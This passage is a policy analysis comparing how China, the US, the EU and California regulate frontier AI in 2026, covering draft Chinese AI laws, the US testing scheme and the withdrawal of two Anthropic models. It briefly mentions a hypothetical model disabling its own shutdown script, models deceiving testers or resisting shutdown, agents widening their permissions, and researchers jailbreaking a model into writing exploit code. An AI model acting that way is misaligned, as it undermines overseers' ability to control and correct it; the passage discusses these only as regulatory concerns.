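The link between Xi's 2026 speech and version 3.0 of the Framework is closer. Both call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in the same order. But Xi had used most of this language in 2025, and TC260 may have begun drafting version 3.0 before the speech. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) recorded a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in September 2026. The timing alone does not establish whether the developer staged the release because of Xi, its own test results or commercial plans.

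### The order to develop faster

In the account of the April 2025 session, one of the six paragraphs on Xi's speech is about risk, and most of the rest is about research, chips, industrial applications and government support. Four days later, Xi visited a Shanghai incubator for more than 100 companies and urged the city to lead in both AI development and governance, according to Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025).

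The State Council's "AI Plus" opinion of August 2025 combines the same instructions. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), a translation of a People's Daily article, reports that the opinion calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But the opinion's main purpose is adoption. It sets officials a target of more than 70% of the market using new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, but no comparable target for safety.

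Chinese officials describe the balance as 发展与安全并重, "giving equal weight to development and safety". The phrase offers little guidance when the two conflict. Suppose a city official is deciding whether to press a local start-up to test a model for three more months. The delay would show up immediately in the city's results, while nobody might ever notice the accident it prevented. But if the model caused a scandal, inspectors could ask why the official had done nothing. The official therefore has good reason to prefer measures that show concern without delaying the release, such as a voluntary pledge or a training course.

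It also matters how likely officials think a danger is. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks), but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's forum on the 2026 speech that while Chinese models lagged behind, officials thought regulating applications was enough. She thinks their attitude is changing as the models approach the frontier, but still describes the requirements on the underlying models as modest.

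Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how China balanced openness and control in the summer of 2026. Moonshot announced the model as Xi spoke in Shanghai and soon afterwards let anyone download it. The People's Daily then celebrated it as a national achievement in the same article that praised China's safety systems. Xi had endorsed both open source and human control in his speech, so officials could support the release without appearing to disobey him.

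The leadership could change this balance quickly. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) says that by July Xi's tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese developers may publish.

### Can Party direction outweigh statute?

The best evidence that a Party document can impose obligations in practice comes from private tutoring. In July 2021, the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council issued an opinion on companies that taught school subjects outside school hours. It required local authorities to stop approving new companies and to make existing ones register as non-profits, and it barred the companies from raising money on the stock market. A large and previously lawful industry collapsed within months. The education ministry's dedicated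 rules on penalties for illegal tutoring took effect only in October 2023.

An AI developer is at least as exposed, because it needs the CAC to accept its filing and may depend on state customers or public funding. If the Party leadership told a company to stop training a particular model, the company would probably stop, even if no statute required it to. A developer that tried to rely on its legal rights would be unlikely to win, because the courts work under Party leadership.

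But the tutoring opinion specified the companies it covered, the conduct to end and the authorities that had to act. If a laboratory's model disabled its own shutdown script, the manager could learn from Xi's speech that AI must stay under human control, but not whether to halt training, whom to inform or which tests the model must pass before work could resume. An official who wanted to discipline the laboratory would first have to decide what it had done wrong.

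The word "controllable", which Party texts have applied to AI for years, adds to the uncertainty. Sheehan explains that it can mean national control over technology, human control over AI or the control of industrial systems. A company that replaced foreign chips with Chinese ones could say it had made its AI more controllable, although its model would be no easier to shut down.

For frontier laboratories, the lack of detail currently matters more than the Party's power, and it is unclear which agency should supply that detail. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026) raised the unanswered question of whether the CAC, the NDRC or a new body is in charge of AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither China nor the United States has an institutional structure with both the expertise to evaluate models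 and the authority to act on the results.

The Central Committee prefers legislation. Its 2024 resolution says that major reforms should have "a solid legal basis" and that successful ones should become law promptly.

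## The AI law China is drafting

China has no comprehensive AI law, and no official draft was public by early December 2026. The State Council has promised AI legislation in its annual plans since 2023, and officials said several times in 2026 that they would speed it up. Legal scholars have published their own drafts, which have no legal force. The two most recent focus more on how people use AI than on how companies train and test frontier models.

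### Legislative plans since 2023

The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). AI Safety in China (2025) reports that the State Council promised the legislature a draft "AI Law" in its plans for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 plan referred only to "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI". That year the legislature instead added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law.

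China returned to the idea of a single broad AI law on 11 May 2026. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes a new plan in which the State Council promises to 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法 ("speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI").

The NDRC, the economic planning agency, then repeated the promise twice. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, said it would speed up work on the "AI Law", according to the industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang also promised separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, so China could end up with several laws.

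### Where the law stands in December 2026

The legislature has committed to less than the State Council has. In its 2026 plan, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress asked "relevant parties" to research and draft AI legislation, and said it would schedule a debate 视情 ("depending on circumstances"). Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), told Legal Daily that this makes AI legislation a preparatory project. The Standing Committee could therefore hold no first reading in 2026 and still keep to its plan.

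Officials have not publicly named the body that is writing the law. When the State Council submits a bill, a ministry usually writes the first version and the Ministry of Justice reviews it. The NDRC may have a leading role, since it has spoken about the law most often, but its statements do not establish that. The CAC would probably find it easier to turn the Framework's advice into duties if it wrote the law, whereas the NDRC's main job is economic growth.

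No official has given a date either. David Cowhig, a translator of Chinese documents, wrote in December that the legislature would discuss a draft in 2027 and pass it that year or in 2028 (Cowhig, *PRC National People's Congress Gathers Inputs for 2027 AI Law Draft*, 2026). His post cites no official timetable. It relies on ChatGPT's answer to a question in which Cowhig had already said that the legislature was set to pass the law the following year.

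Earlier laws are a better guide to the pace. A bill normally goes through three readings, and the Standing Committee publishes the text for comment after the first. The Data Security Law took about a year from first reading to adoption, and the Personal Information Protection Law took about ten months. If the AI law had its first reading in April 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would pass between February and April 2028. Companies would then probably have some months to prepare before it took effect.

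### Four drafts by scholars

The State Council's 2023 announcement prompted scholars to write model laws. CASS published the first that August. A group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) published another in March 2024, and scholars at Nanjing and Zhejiang universities released theirs in 2026.

| Draft | When it would cover a frontier model | Penalties | Closest foreign rule |
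|---|---|---|---|
| CASS, first version | If the model is on a "negative list" of AI that needs a permit | Fines | None; Article 55 and SB 53 require no permit |
| CUPL | If its computing power, parameters or scale of use reach a set level | Fines | Article 55 |
| Nanjing | If it counts as a high-risk activity | No fines reported | The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems |
| Zhejiang | Once someone matches the model to a task | No fines reported; damages for those at fault | The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems |

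Suppose a company in Shanghai has trained, but not yet released, a model that can break into well-defended networks without help. Under the first CASS draft, the company would have needed a permit to develop the model if the authorities had put such systems on the list. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required less. Under the CUPL draft, a large enough model would be "critical AI", and its developer would have extra safety duties whatever the model's purpose.

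The company's position under the Nanjing draft is less certain. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, high-risk activities include those that could trigger systemic risk through capabilities such as automated decision-making, social mobilisation or "cross-border diffusion". That summary does not list hacking, although the model might qualify as a danger to safety or major property. Articles 29 to 36 give developers, providers, deployers and users different duties, but the draft is only 13 pages long, and the scholars deliberately left the details to later rules. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wants a separate statute on risk regulation, which would presumably contain most of a frontier developer's duties.

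That design could leave the law with weak penalties. Ministry rules can create only small fines, so larger ones would have to come from the short basic law itself, another statute or a State Council regulation.

According to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), the Zhejiang scholars grade AI by how much a system can do on its own, how reliable and controllable it is, and how much harm its task could cause. The project's leader, Sun Xiaoxia, argues that risk comes from a mismatch between the three. A system that acts continuously but cannot recognise when something has gone wrong might be acceptable for sorting photographs but not for running a ventilator. Operators would have to assess each version for a particular use and setting, and reassess it when the system or the task changed.

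The Shanghai company's model would probably get the top grade for autonomy, but if the company had not yet given it a task, there would be nothing to compare that grade with. Sun says the rules should cover research and testing too, and the draft bans the development of prohibited applications outright. Sun accepts that the drafters still have to work out how to test reliability and how large a gap counts as a mismatch. A regulator could not enforce the central duty until someone settled both points.

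None of the four drafts is known to copy SB 53's central duty to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### What happens to the Framework's advice

The CASS and CUPL drafts first appeared before TC260 published the Framework, so their original versions cannot have borrowed from it. The Nanjing and Zhejiang drafts came later. The second Zhejiang version, released on 7 November 2026, has detailed rules on agents, which 杨 (2026) describes in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*.

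| Advice in the Framework | Treatment in the Nanjing and Zhejiang drafts |
|---|---|
| Grade systems by setting, intelligence and scale of use | Sun names the same three criteria and adds autonomy and data sensitivity |
| Keep agents within their permissions | A duty: permissions may not exceed what the task needs, and an agent may not widen them by reinterpreting the task |
| Leave final decisions to people | A duty for actions with serious or irreversible results, such as transfers or deleting important data; limits set in advance can replace confirmation |
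| Let operators stop a system at once | Users may pause a task, and companies must stop any further steps within their control |
| Keep weapons data out of training | No such duty reported; the Nanjing draft bans terrorist uses |
| Watch for models that deceive testers or resist shutdown | No specific duty reported |
| Prepare for AI that speeds up its own improvement | No duty reported |

Most of the advice that survives concerns things a customer would notice. Li Wenlong, who drafted the agent rules, used a food order as an example. An agent asked to compare two restaurants' prices may not go on to buy a meal. If an order is paid for twice, investigators would have to find out whether the agent or the payment system repeated the instruction, and each company would be liable according to its fault, its control and its contribution to the loss. The Supreme People's Court took a similar approach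 in September. Such disputes will reach the courts whether or not China passes an AI law, which may be why the scholars gave them so much space.

The Framework advice missing from the draft law concerns what happens inside a laboratory, where there are no customers to complain. The duty to stop an agent covers only steps within a company's control, so a developer that had never built an independent off switch could argue that the agent's next steps were beyond its control. A law requiring the Framework's circuit breakers would close that gap.

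Open models might get lighter treatment. In a May 2025 essay summarised by AI Safety in China, Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin proposed exempting some open-source developers from liability and from duties such as algorithm registration. To qualify, a developer would have to publish risk assessments, add safeguards and fix vulnerabilities, among other conditions. The exemption would therefore require some of the precautions that the Framework recommends. Earning money from a model could disqualify it. Many leading Chinese developers release their weights for free but charge for access through their own servers, so they might get no exemption.

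### One law or many small rules

Supporters of a comprehensive law say companies need clear rules. Yu Fei, a vice-president of CUPL, argues in The Beijing News' *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* (2026) that scattered rules, inconsistent standards and unclear liability add to the burden on business, and that a single system of law would settle the principles, duties and liability for harm. Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, makes a different case in ScienceNet's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026). Li says AI has become a system that acts in the world, and wants a basic law soon that would identify risks by what AI can do as well as by where it is used. Grading by capability would make it easier to regulate a dangerous model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

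Concordia AI reports that two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a unified law, saying that conditions were "not ripe" and that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Zhi prefers to begin with 小快灵 ("small, fast and flexible") rules and build a fuller system from them. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), which excerpts the interview with Zhi and Dai Xin of Peking University, argues that rules for each industry can be more precise because risks differ greatly between industries, and that courts, cities and pilot schemes can try out ideas before the legislature adopts them nationally.

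Some of those trials are under way. Hangzhou and Xiamen both published draft AI regulations in July 2026, and Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes local laws as trial runs for national rules on AI safety. But both drafts are regulations to promote the AI industry, so legislators may learn more from them about helping companies than about restraining them.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Zhang, who led one of the comprehensive drafts, also supports starting with small, targeted rules and adding AI provisions to other laws, such as the road traffic safety law, with a comprehensive law to follow eventually. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) reports an early consensus that China can neither write a comprehensive law in one step nor leave AI unregulated. Experts it interviewed cited the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to regulate while it is new, but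 its dangers are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to control.

The case for waiting is weaker for frontier models than for AI in hospitals or cars. A health ministry can write rules for medical AI, but a general-purpose model in training belongs to no industry, so rules made sector by sector may miss it entirely. Version 3.0 of the Framework also reports some of the dangers of such models in existing systems, so they are no longer hard to foresee. A comprehensive law would not solve this problem by itself, as the Zhejiang draft shows, but a short State Council regulation on frontier models could, and it would not need three readings in the legislature.

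A modest law could still strengthen China's existing rules. The China Daily interview recommends moving algorithm registration and security assessments into higher-level legislation when the time is right, to give them more authority. If the legislature wrote the filing requirement for AI services into law, the CAC could openly run it as a licensing system and heavily fine companies that launch without a licence.

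## The US voluntary testing scheme and the June 2026 withdrawal order

No federal law requires American developers to have a frontier model tested before release. Yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, writes of a "de facto AI model licensing system". The label refers to the voluntary testing scheme that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 and to the following weeks, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and OpenAI limited the first release of its next model at the government's request.

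### What the order asks of developers

The executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mainly with cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then choose to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered
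- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come before the public launch. If a developer planned to give a model to a few security firms on 1 October, the government could start testing on 1 September. The order sets no limit on the time between the partner release and the public launch.

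A developer that declines faces no penalty under the order. Section 3(c) rules out reading the scheme as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. The benchmark is also much narrower than TC260's Framework. It measures cyber capabilities, so resisting shutdown or helping someone make a nerve agent would not in itself bring a model under the scheme.

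### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

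The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the technique narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government has not published evidence against the results.

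On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

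### The power behind the letter

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. This letter bound only Anthropic, and only for the two models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

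Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation doesn't fit the letter well, because the letter also covered ordinary civilian use in other countries, such as a Canadian accountant using Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet.

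It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Someone who received a copy of a model's weights would have the technology itself, while an ordinary user receives only the model's answers. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

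The department could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing, because the rules on release inside the country exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein also suggests that answers useful for building cyberweapons may themselves be controlled technology. That argument would support blocking those answers better than it would support a ban on all foreign use. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but notes that export controls had not traditionally applied to remote access, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them.

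### How a company can challenge such a letter

A company can apply for the licence, appeal within the department or go to court, but each route has serious drawbacks. Appeals normally go to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, but his own superior had signed the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

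A company could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it. Instead, the company would have to show that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Judicial review of agency action*, the government can also give the judge classified evidence that the company is not allowed to see.

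Anthropic chose to negotiate, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results from cooperation than from litigation. If they follow that advice, courts will have few chances to decide how far the power extends.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners instead of the general public. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each customer, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch.

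Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree, but it explains only part of OpenAI's cooperation. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the withdrawal. Since 2024, both companies had also let the Commerce Department's testing unit examine models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. The threat of export controls better explains why OpenAI accepted restrictions it openly disliked.

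### What the government has disclosed

The June order is public, but the detailed rules of the scheme are not. On 3 August, a White House official said the rules were complete but did not describe them. Officials met invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will see the details. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports one provision, that nothing in the rules restricts open models after their release. The rules were still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

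Conner lists three open questions: which models the scheme covers, who has access to its rules, and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, so the scheme does not seem to have stopped all such sharing.

Keeping the tests secret is partly justified, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass without making it safer. But this doesn't justify hiding how long a review takes or how a company can contest the result. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold for computing power or capabilities, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish an account of their own precautions, but nobody outside the federal scheme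 can compare those with what officials found.

### Is this a licensing system?

Conner makes the fuller case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let the government set the standard for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. It adds that a company refusing a "voluntary" request does so knowing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticises Trump, but the argument has support elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation generally favours lighter regulation, yet *What Should Be Done* (2026), which it published, recounts its author's prediction, made as soon as Trump signed the order, that the order would work as an involuntary approval system.

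A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial has a sound legal basis, because a developer that stays out of the scheme and releases its model breaks no law, whereas under a licensing system, releasing a model without a license would be illegal. An article in Just Security adds that the order could not have created a permit requirement without statutory authority. But the Commerce Department did not need the order to act against Anthropic, because it relied on the export-control statute.

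That statute also limits the department to controlling foreign access, so a company that could verify its users' nationality could keep serving Americans. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect this information. American customers might therefore keep their access if the department sent a second letter.

A licence also protects the company that holds it. Anthropic worked with the government for weeks before launch to test Fable 5's safeguards, but still had to withdraw the model three days after release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing, because the decision was arbitrary and came after customers had started using the model. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

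"De facto licensing" describes the release of GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI waited for permission and launched when it came. It is less certain that a lasting system exists, because the evidence is limited to one withdrawal and one delayed release, both of which began before officials had finished the scheme's rules. Later releases may have gone through the same process, but the secrecy makes this hard to check.

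### The parallel with Chinese filing

In both China and the US, a formally voluntary text has force because a government agency controls access to the model. Chinese companies follow the recommended standard for generative AI because the CAC will not accept their filing otherwise. American companies have reason to cooperate with the voluntary scheme because the Commerce Department can cut off their foreign users. Each government also has legal reasons not to call its procedure a licence.

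| | Chinese filing | US scheme and export power |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Every company offering a covered service to the public | Developers that volunteer, and any company that receives a letter |
| What officials examine | Mainly whether answers are lawful and politically acceptable | Mainly cyber capabilities |
| Standard | Published, with pass rates | Classified benchmark; no published test for sending a letter |
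| Timing | Before launch | Before release under the scheme; at any time by letter |
| Use inside the company | Not covered | The June letter barred foreign employees from using the models |
| Public record | List of services that completed the filing | No official list |

The procedures differ, however. A start-up in Beijing can read the standard, run the tests itself and look up which services have completed the filing. It may still wait months for an answer, but it knows that it has to file and roughly what officials will test. A start-up in San Francisco has no duty to file and can launch immediately. But if its model is very good at hacking, it cannot look up what would prompt the Commerce Department to intervene, and Anthropic's case suggests that showing the model to the government first does not guarantee that the company will avoid a letter.

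## One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to offer it to the public in the EU, California and China. Before the launch, its testers find that people with some laboratory training get much further towards making a biological weapon with the model than with textbooks and a search engine. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and has subsidiaries in all three places.

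The training run uses 20 times the EU's compute threshold and twice California's, and the company's revenue is far above the $500 million at which California's heavier duties begin, so both laws apply in full. In China, the company falls under the filing rules because it plans to serve the public.

### From training to release

| Stage | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10^25 operations; no permission needed | Publish a safety framework and follow it; no permission needed | Filter and document the training data for the later filing; no permission from the CAC needed |
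| Internal use | Disputed | Send the state confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | No filing duty |
| Discovery | Assess and reduce the risk; no deadline for reporting a test result | Do what the framework promises; no duty to report a test result as an incident | No known duty to report or reduce this risk |
| Release | No approval needed, but the company must reduce the risk and send the AI Office a model report | Publish a summary of the finding; SB 53 allows the release unless the framework rules it out | No launch until the CAC accepts the filing; the published test requires no weapons questions |
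| After release | Report serious incidents and keep reducing the risk; the Commission can restrict or recall the model | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Keep testing the answers; regulators can suspend the service |

None of the three regimes clearly requires the company to alert a regulator on the day its testers make the discovery. The EU and California tie their reporting deadlines to incidents, and an alarming test result is not an incident. Lawmakers narrowed several categories of incident in SB 53 to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California Assembly analysis. In the EU, the finding might come up earlier, in the AI Office's compliance talks with the company.

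The company might argue that its finding is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the law excludes information that is already public in a similar form. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, though, the information must be available from "a source other than a foundation model". The company could therefore cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot that gives the same answers.

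At release, the EU's duty is the most demanding of the three, but the Act sets no figure for how far the company must reduce the risk. Suppose testers got useful answers in 60 of 100 attempts before the company added safeguards and in 3 of 100 afterwards. The company would say it had cut the risk by 95%. The AI Office could reply that a determined attacker would try more often, and that the three remaining answers covered the hardest step. It could ask the company to restrict those functions to verified biologists. If the company refused, the Commission could restrict the model's availability in the EU.

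California would leave that choice to the company, unless the company's own framework forbade the release. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. A company could comply by describing a review in which its chief executive makes the final decision.

In China, the company could pass the published content test without anyone asking the model about pathogens. The outcome would depend on what officials chose to ask in their own tests.

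The regimes also affect one another. If the company launched in California first, its public report would give Chinese officials a reason to ask about biological weapons. Regulators learn from what companies publish, as the EU did with the Hugging Face attack. The company could redact dangerous details from the report, but it would still have to summarise its assessment results.

### What a breach could cost

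| Measure | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine | 3% of €10 billion, which is more than the alternative of €15 million | €300 million |
| Maximum SB 53 penalty | $1 million per violation; for example, four violations | $4 million |
| Fine for ignoring China's algorithm filing rules | Ceiling in the 2022 rules | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) |
| Fine for forbidden content in China, in the worst cases | Ceiling in the Cybersecurity Law | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) |
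| Refusal of the Chinese filing | Lost sales, if China would have brought in 5% of turnover | €500 million a year |

The four violations in California might be breaking the framework, leaving the test results out of the public report, making a misleading statement about them and failing to report a later incident. Matching the EU figure would take more than 300 violations at the maximum penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million per violation, according to the California Assembly analysis, so the same four violations would have brought penalties of up to $40 million.

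Neither Chinese fine punishes the company for failing to reduce a biological risk. The smaller one is for skipping a procedure. The larger one might apply if the chatbot gave users weapon recipes and regulators treated the recipes as information the law forbids.

Losing the Chinese market would cost the company far more than either fine, though a developer that never meant to sell there would lose nothing. At €500 million a year in Chinese sales, a refusal lasting just over seven months would cost the company more in sales than the largest EU fine. The loss in profit would be smaller, because the company would also save the cost of serving those customers.

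The EU comparison also changes when lost sales are included. If the EU brought in a quarter of the company's turnover, the €300 million fine would equal about 44 days of EU sales, so a longer withdrawal from the market would cost more than the fine. Cornelißen describes a recall as the sharpest instrument in the AI Act, which is consistent with these figures for a company of this size.

Maximum fines are poor measures of expected cost because they leave out the likelihood of a penalty and its likely size. Suppose the company thinks there is a 5% chance that the Commission will fine it, and that the fine would be €30 million, a tenth of the maximum. The expected cost is 0.05 × €30 million = €1.5 million. Suppose it also sees a 30% chance that Chinese officials will hold up its filing for six months, which would lose it €250 million in sales. The expected loss is 0.3 × €250 million = €75 million,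 or 50 times as much. These probabilities are invented. Nobody has a good basis for better ones yet, because the Commission has not fined a developer under the Act and no SB 53 penalty is public.

The penalty cap in one law also does not limit what a company might pay under another. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count violations generously. If a court counted a misleading safety claim once for each of 200,000 customers, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related advertising law, at $1,250 per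 violation.

There is no cap on how much an injunction can cost a company. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop its risky activities. Four days earlier, four nonprofits asked for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026). An order that kept the company in the example from releasing its main product for a year could cost it billions. If the company were American, the Commerce Department might also cut off its foreign users with a letter, as it did with Anthropic in June.

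### Candid and reckless, or careful and secretive

Suppose the company's framework promises only to test for biological risks and apply whatever safeguards management thinks fit. The company publishes its test results in full, says it considers the risk acceptable and releases the model with little more than a warning in the terms of use. It has probably complied with SB 53, but it has probably breached Article 55 because it identified a severe risk and did almost nothing to reduce it.

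A second company builds excellent safeguards and lets only vetted biologists use the dangerous functions, but publishes nothing. It violates SB 53, although its model is much safer than the first company's. It may well meet the EU's duty to reduce the risk, and it can send its evidence to the AI Office in confidence. In China, either company could launch after passing the same content test.

The result in California would be different if the reckless company had promised in its framework to hold back such a model until outside testers failed to get past its safeguards. The release would then break SB 53. The statute would be enforcing a substantive duty, but one that the developer wrote for itself and could have left out.

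The Code of Practice, by contrast, makes Article 55 more procedural. A signatory shows its compliance largely through documents, and a company with a very high tolerance for biological risk could complete each of them on time. The AI Office could still object that the company had not reduced the risk enough, but judging whether a classifier would stop a skilled microbiologist takes more expertise than noticing that a report is missing.

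China's filing process imposes strong substantive requirements on content. Officials can keep a service off the market because of its output about history or ethnicity, however openly the developer describes its methods. The published test sets no comparable standard for biological weapons and does not require the developer to publish its results.

### The argument over the two kinds of duty

Supporters of disclosure base their case on the weakness of the science. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A disclosure duty lets governments collect evidence before they choose.

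Biological risk illustrates the difficulty. A model can answer written questions about viruses very well and still be of limited use to someone who lacks the manual skills to grow one. A better test might compare novices who use the model in a laboratory with novices who don't, but this could take months and would have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous pathogens. If a legislature wrote today's most popular written test into law, developers would train their models to pass it, and the results would soon be a poor measure of the danger.

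China's filing standard shows how a fixed test can become outdated. The standard lists 31 risks, none of which is help with weapons, and a developer can satisfy it by concentrating on those risks. Under a disclosure rule, outside researchers could compare several companies' methods and drop the ones that failed.

Disclosure, however, relies on customers leaving, journalists noticing or lawmakers acting, all of which take time. SB 53 lets a company publish its report when it releases the model, so the public might learn of the danger when a terrorist could already be using the model. If the company had also released the weights, nobody could recall every copy.

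Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued in the *Science* article "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable AI and to halt it in response to worrying capabilities. They also argued that developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as companies do in aviation. The signatories included Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, two of the advisers behind China's AI safety association, so support for such powers extends beyond Western critics of the industry.

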